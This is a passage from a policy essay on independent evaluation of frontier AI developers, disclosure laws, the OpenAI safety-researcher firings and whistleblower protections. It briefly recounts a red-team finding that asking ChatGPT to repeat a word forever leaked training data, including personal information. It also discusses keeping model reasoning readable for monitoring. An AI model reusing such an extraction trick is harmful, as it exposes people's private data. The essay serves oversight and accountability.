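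Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted IVOs, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without such powers, the government might have to wait until the danger was acute before acting on an IVO's report that a framework was inadequate. Fathom also supported the provision that lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable.

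The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine it with other AI bills for a floor vote in December.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the president. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

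A company that broke this pledge would face embarrassment but no fine. The accord also covers a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The committee could give evaluators a more direct route to people who can delay a release, if companies let them use it. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers a wide range of work, from a consultant's review of paperwork to METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

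### The rules compared

"None reported" in the table means that published summaries of the rule mention no such duty.

| Rule | Must an outsider evaluate? | Who chooses and pays? | What reaches an authority? | What does the public see? | May the developer redact? | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its code (in force) | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developer chooses; no rule on payment | Model Report, with outside reports where contracts allow | A summary, where necessary | Yes for the public; for the AI Office, only under national security law | No, but the Commission can order safety measures |
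| California SB 53 (in force) | No | Developer, if it uses one | Summaries of internal risk; incident reports | Framework; summary of results and of outsiders' role | Yes, with reasons | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Developer, if it uses one | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | None reported |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (from 2028 and 2029) | No | Developer, if it uses one | IVO's methods and funding | Register of auditors, without findings | No published findings to redact | No |
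| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, yearly | Developer | Audit summary and redacted report | The same | Yes | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, yearly, for very large developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Incident and internal risk reports | Audit summary and redacted report | Yes | None reported |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Pledged | No rule | No duty | No duty | No limit | No |

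No rule in the table stops developers from routinely choosing their own evaluators. Taking that choice away from the companies being audited was one of the main changes in the Gujarat trial. None of the rules is known to require a developer to answer an evaluator's findings by a deadline, as British justice secretaries must when they receive an Urgent Notification.

### Objections to mandated disclosure

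Developers object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets to competitors. This is a good argument for redacting the public version, which every binding disclosure law in the table allows, but a weaker one against confidential access of the kind Byrne requested. Under the EU code, it isn't a valid reason to redact the AI Office's copy. Illinois lawmakers added protections for proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Developers still decide first what counts as a secret, but California requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years, so the evidence would still exist if the attorney general questioned that decision in that time.

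Security is a harder problem, because an authority that collected full reports from every developer would hold a list of the industry's weaknesses and become a target for spies. Officials could read the most sensitive passages at the developer's offices, or receive them only after the developer had fixed the faults they describe. Either arrangement would reduce the damage from a leak without hiding the evaluator's conclusion.

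Mandated disclosure could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Suppose a test costs a company $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and catching the flaw early would save $20 million. The test is worth $3 million on average. If the company must publish any flaw it finds, and publishing would lose it $25 million in sales, running the test loses $2 million on average, so the company is better off not running it.

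SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because a company that promises fewer assessments in its framework will have fewer results to summarise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, though it doesn't attribute this to disclosure rules. The usual response is to require companies to run the tests as well as publish the results, as the EU code does for signatories. Giving companies time to fix flaws before publication would also help. In the example, the test would again be worth running if publishing an already fixed flaw cost the company only $10 million.

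Critics also expect audits to become box-ticking. This happened in Gujarat even though the law prescribed exactly what auditors should measure, whereas an Illinois auditor will be checking a company against its own vague promises. The FRONTIER Act would take the better approach of asking auditors to judge whether those promises are adequate, but this requires a standard of adequacy.

AI auditing has no settled standard yet. At a California Senate hearing in July 2025, opponents of AB 1405 objected that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and supporters compared it with financial auditing, according to the machine-written summary in Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The comparison gives the supporters only limited help, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules. SB 813 begins to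 address this by setting up working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to identify standards. Until they do, auditors can still check plain facts, such as whether a monitoring system was running.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of AB 1405 also raised concerns about cost. The computing alone can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in model credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. That is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue at which Illinois starts to require audits, so companies of that size can afford it more easily than most evaluators can. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and the model METR used was from the same family as one involved in the attack. If a law requires an evaluation but doesn't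 say who provides the computing power, evaluators are left dependent on the developer.

### Evidence of compliance

There is little evidence yet about how well these laws work, because many of their requirements have not taken effect. Illinois will not require developers to be audited until 2028, and California's register of auditors is not due until 2029.

The laws rely on frameworks that companies have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides a baseline by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make much firmer promises without inventing new methods. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

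SB 53 lets California fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but according to the same study, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court case or guidance from the attorney general would clarify this.

In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research had accelerated. This is stronger evidence about a published document, but METR relied on access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily and that neither SB 53 nor the EU code would have guaranteed.

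## Protection for staff and evaluators who disagree

An evaluator working inside a company needs employees willing to talk. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its main technical contact at OpenAI was a safety researcher, Tomek Korbak. OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. METR had published its report five weeks earlier.

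### The dismissals at OpenAI

Balesni and Korbak had been arguing inside OpenAI that people should remain able to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI staff had used records of this reasoning to investigate the break-in. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

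In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was also dealing with Greenblatt, because METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs. They communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

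On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI tried to find the source. Its security staff asked several people, including the three researchers, to meetings, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

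Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI implied on his exit call that he had leaked intellectual property to outside safety organisations. He denied this and invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

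OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

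### What neither side has shown

In the statements reported that month, OpenAI did not identify any confidential information that the three had passed on. The three say they never shared any outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets or exposing itself to a lawsuit, but that wouldn't explain why, according to the researchers, it gave them nothing in writing.

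The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI fired them for their views. Other OpenAI staff also criticised the company in public, so OpenAI could have punished many others if criticism alone were the reason. Korbak himself had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and by her count so had 1,385 other people.

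The deleted messages might have proved a leak or cleared the researchers, so their loss weakens both sides' cases. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. It would help to know whether OpenAI found the same settings on the phones of other people it questioned, and whether those people kept their jobs. The researchers' account would be much more plausible if employees who used disappearing messages but had not argued about safety stayed on.

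Even an honest search for a leak would fall mainly on people like Korbak, who talk to outside evaluators every week, because investigators start with staff who have outside contacts. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive was, because nobody outside the investigation knows which conversation broke the rules.

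### After the dismissals

The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to honor its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep models' reasoning readable, and to let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. They also wanted written rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as thezvi quotes the letter. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations.

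OpenAI's November rules for embedded assessors are clearer but restrictive, because assessors must involve the company when an unapproved employee contacts them. Anthropic was more open when it admitted METR. It told employees that they should share information except in listed categories, such as model architecture, so employees can work out in advance what is forbidden.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. The letter also says that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two other employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its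 newest models during tests. Citing The New York Times, it says the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its answer to an earlier letter from Casar.

The 20 members belonged to the minority party and could only request answers. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, a committee could demand the answers by subpoena.

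### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

That year another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the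 risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a more recent case. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

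### Whistleblower law for AI

Laws can address this difficulty by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. California's SB 53 has protected some staff of frontier developers since January 2026. An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

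SB 53 applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or another such employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They may report a danger that breaks no law if they have reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

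SB 53's special protections don't cover contractors, outside evaluators or employees in other roles, such as an accountant who notices that the company has cut its monitoring budget. Other California law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers many more people. It protects employees, self-employed workers, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, as long as they learned of the breach through their work. It also protects organisations connected to the person who reports, and it forbids retaliation such as blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services. An outside evaluator's staff would therefore probably qualify for protection, and the evaluator itself might too. The directive does not clearly forbid a developer from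 choosing a different evaluator next time, which is the threat evaluators worry about most.

The directive covers conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of a rule, so it doesn't cover unregulated risks. An employee who thinks a company is ignoring a systemic risk can still report that as a breach of the AI Act. People can report internally or go straight to an authority, and may go public if nobody acts in time or the danger is imminent. But each member state applies the directive through its own law, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce its protections against an American employer.

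The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend protection beyond California. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category includes dangers that don't involve breaking a law.

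The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let someone who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department and go to court if it had made no decision after 180 days. A successful complainant would get their job back with double back pay. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, employers use agreements that discourage staff from approaching the government. The bill would address this by barring employers from removing these rights by contract or forcing the dispute into arbitration.

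Evaluators would gain much less. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, and most evaluators pay their own staff. A self-employed tester who stayed independent by refusing OpenAI's compensation might also lose the bill's protection, unless a court treated free use of the models as pay.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in early November 2026. Senator Grassley had tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. The bill has sponsors in both parties, but they will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

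| | California SB 53 (in force) | EU directive (in force for the AI Act) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Those who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Individual contractors | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer pays them |
| Outside evaluators' staff | No | Probably | Mostly no |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if catastrophic | Only if they defeat a rule's purpose | Yes, if substantial and specific |
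| Protected recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Internal channels and authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |

None of the three rules would clearly protect what Korbak says OpenAI fired him for. The Californian law and the federal bill both let an employee warn a manager or a government official, but neither lists independent evaluators as recipients. Balesni's conversations about his proposal with a board member and a senior executive might qualify if he could show a sufficiently serious danger, but his conversations with Greenblatt would not. Aschenbrenner's complaint to the board about security would fit the federal bill well, but his document for outside researchers would not.

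### Safe harbour for outside testers

People who test a public AI product without an invitation can lose their accounts or receive a lawyer's letter, because someone checking whether a chatbot will help build a weapon sends much the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. Many developers' terms of service forbid such requests whatever the purpose.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their products in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing problems. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue these testers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for this work. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

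A criminal could claim to be a researcher to get this protection, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted third parties, such as universities, vet applicants beforehand. Vetting by the developer itself would be cheaper, but the developer could then favour friendly researchers. They also suggested giving researchers a fair way to appeal if their accounts are suspended. Developers already promise similar protection to people who look for ordinary security holes, but those promises often don't cover other problems, such as a model that gives dangerous advice.

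A safe harbour protects testing without granting access, so it wouldn't help an evaluator who needs an unreleased model. But it would stop developers from excluding critics from their public products, so evaluators could check claims about those products without being invited.

### A system for reporting flaws

A tester protected by a safe harbour still needs somewhere to send the finding. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. This worked well, but the researchers had to decide for themselves whom to tell and how long to wait.

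Longpre and a larger group of colleagues propose a more organised system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A tester would follow agreed rules, such as not harming users, and fill in a standard report. The report would identify the system and version and explain how to reproduce the flaw, how serious it is and whom it might affect. The developer would receive these reports through a programme that covers far more than security holes, and would protect people who use it in good faith. A central body would pass each report to everyone else who needs it.

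The central body is the most useful addition. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, and thousands of businesses build products on a few models. Without a coordinator, whoever finds the trick has to contact them all or hope that the first company they tell warns the others. Before Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox's customers similarly relied on the reactor manufacturer to pass on warnings.

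A central body could also count reports and show how long each developer took to fix the reported flaws. But it would be a tempting target for hackers, and somebody would have to sort serious reports from many trivial ones. The system suits flaws that someone can demonstrate, but if an evaluator concludes that a company's argument about risk is weak, as METR did in May, there is no prompt to reproduce and no obvious fix.

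### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Disputes over judgement need a procedure that makes someone examine the argument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one since around 1980, called the differing professional opinion. It is open to employees and contractors who disagree with an established position on the agency's work, and proceeds as follows:

1. The employee first raises the disagreement informally with a supervisor.
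2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the NRC's position, the reasons it is wrong and the likely consequences of leaving it unchanged.
3. A programme manager checks that the dispute qualifies and sends it to the head of the relevant office.
4. The office head appoints a panel of three, one of them from names that the employee has put forward.
5. The panel agrees with the employee on what the dispute is about, investigates, and sends the office head a report.
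6. The office head makes a decision and gives the employee the reasons.
7. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior career official, and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets staff record an objection to a document before the agency adopts it.

The employee's say in who sits on the panel matters most here. At Thiokol, the managers who heard the engineers' objections to launching Challenger also had to answer to the customer. The NRC's panel is not entirely independent, since the office head chooses the other two members and may be defending their own decision. But the employee has an ally on the panel and a right to reasons for the outcome.

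People seldom use the procedure. When Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, submitted his opinion in the summer of 2013, the NRC, an agency of nearly 4,000 people, numbered it the second that year. Peck argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should close until its owner showed that it did. The panel disagreed, as did the official who heard his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

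The NRC rejected Peck's finding but didn't suppress it, and outsiders could read the agency's reasons. We can't tell from one case how often such panels change a decision. A low number of cases could mean that staff mostly agree with the agency, settle their disputes informally or are afraid to file.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy and can't get a proper hearing through normal routes. Supervisors may not block a message that an employee has marked as dissent. The policy planning staff, who advise the secretary of state directly, acknowledge the message within two working days and send copies to the secretary and other senior officials. The staff must normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid retaliation.

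Staff send only about four or five messages in a typical year, by common estimates, although some have many signatures. In 2016, 51 officials called for American air strikes on the Syrian government. In 2017, about 1,000 opposed President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Neither message changed the policy. The White House press secretary responded to the second by suggesting that the signatories accept the president's programme or leave.

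An older case shows the limits of a rule against retaliation. In April 1971 the American consul general in Dhaka, Archer Blood, forwarded his staff's dissent against Washington's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon kept the policy and recalled Blood.

In a message on July 13, 2021, officials at the US embassy in Kabul, 23 in all, warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on August 15. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read the message and some of its recommended steps were already under way. The warning therefore reached him within weeks but still came too late to change much. A 60-day deadline would have expired after the city fell, so a channel for urgent dangers needs a shorter one.

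When a House committee demanded that message in 2023, the department at first refused, arguing that staff would be less candid if they expected Congress to read their dissents. It eventually let members read a copy in private with the signatories' names removed. The department's argument has some force because dissent addressed to a minister differs from an evaluator's report, and people may say more in confidence to a superior who listens.

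Both procedures give dissenters a reply but no power over the decision. That seems right, since a regulator that stopped work whenever one employee objected would get very little done. The Dissent Channel is weaker because officials who report to the secretary handle the reply, while the NRC's panel has to investigate. AI developers could copy the panel fairly easily, perhaps with an outside evaluator as the third member.

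### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees expose a large share of the wrongdoing that becomes public, according to research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used news reports and legal records to identify who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, about 7%.

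The people whose job was to find fraud found a minority of it, which is a reason not to rely on formal auditors alone. This result may understate auditors' value, though, since they may also have prevented frauds that never entered the sample.

Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. Of the whistleblowers the researchers could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Some may already have been in trouble before they spoke up. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers from a fraud, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward.

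The same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine their predecessor's work closely. The economists based their estimate on a comparison between how much fraud was found at these companies and the usual rate. Unexpectedly replacing an AI developer's evaluator could produce a similar estimate of missed findings, if there were enough evaluators to try it.

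### Why federal staff stay silent

People keep quiet about wrongdoing mainly because they expect nobody to act on a report, rather than because they fear punishment. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has surveyed them about wrongdoing since 1980. In its early surveys, about 70% of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity had not reported it. The belief that nothing would be done was their most common reason, and it still was in 1992 and 2010.

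The share of silent employees who mentioned fear rose from about 20% in 1980 to 37% in 1983, although Congress had passed new protections in 1978. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those whose employers had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced retaliation or threats. These are employees' own perceptions, and the board did not investigate each case. Some employees may also have called reporting pointless rather than admit they were afraid.

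A simple calculation shows how the two reasons interact. Suppose an employee values getting a problem fixed at 100, would lose 200 from retaliation, and has a one in three chance of facing it. The expected loss from reporting is about 67, so the employee speaks up only if the chance of a fix is above 67%. If the organisation acts on half of all reports, the employee stays silent. Halving the risk of retaliation would change that, and so would acting on 70% of reports. The numbers are invented, apart from the one in three chance, but they illustrate why a company that protects its critics and ignores what they report should expect few reports.

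The warnings about monitoring described in Casar's letter fit the surveys. The two employees spoke up, executives heard them, and the tests continued. A colleague who saw that exchange would have learned that warnings don't work, even if nobody suffered for giving one.

### Confidentiality and mistaken reports

Employers have good reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. The arguments for redacting trade secrets also apply to what staff disclose, and a leaked model design can't be made secret again. OpenAI would have been entitled to fire anyone who gave a journalist the design of Astra, whatever that person thought about safety.

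But the strength of this argument depends on who receives the information. It is weak against a report to a regulator or a manager, which is why all three whistleblower rules start with such reports. Under the EU directive, a qualifying report doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality, even when it contains trade secrets. An evaluator such as METR falls between a regulator and a journalist. It has signed a confidentiality agreement and restricts what its own staff say, so telling METR something is much less risky than publishing it.

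A legislature could therefore add evaluators under such agreements to the list of protected recipients, excluding a few categories of information such as model architecture. Developers might respond by inviting fewer evaluators. Anthropic's instruction that employees should talk to METR suggests that at least one developer could accept the change.

Mistaken reports also cost money. If a company spends $20,000 investigating each report and one in 20 is right, it spends $400,000 for every real problem it finds. That is much less than the cost of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it leaves out the harm to wrongly accused colleagues and the time of managers, who may stop reading reports carefully after repeated false alarms. A panel that can quickly dismiss weak cases reduces both.

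Malicious reports are hard to detect, because an employee who expects to be fired can file a complaint and then call the dismissal retaliation. The laws address this by protecting only people who reasonably believe what they report, and the EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports. Employers can also protect themselves by recording concerns about an employee's conduct when they arise. A company with dated records and specific written reasons could show a court, in private if necessary, that it would have dismissed the person even without the report.
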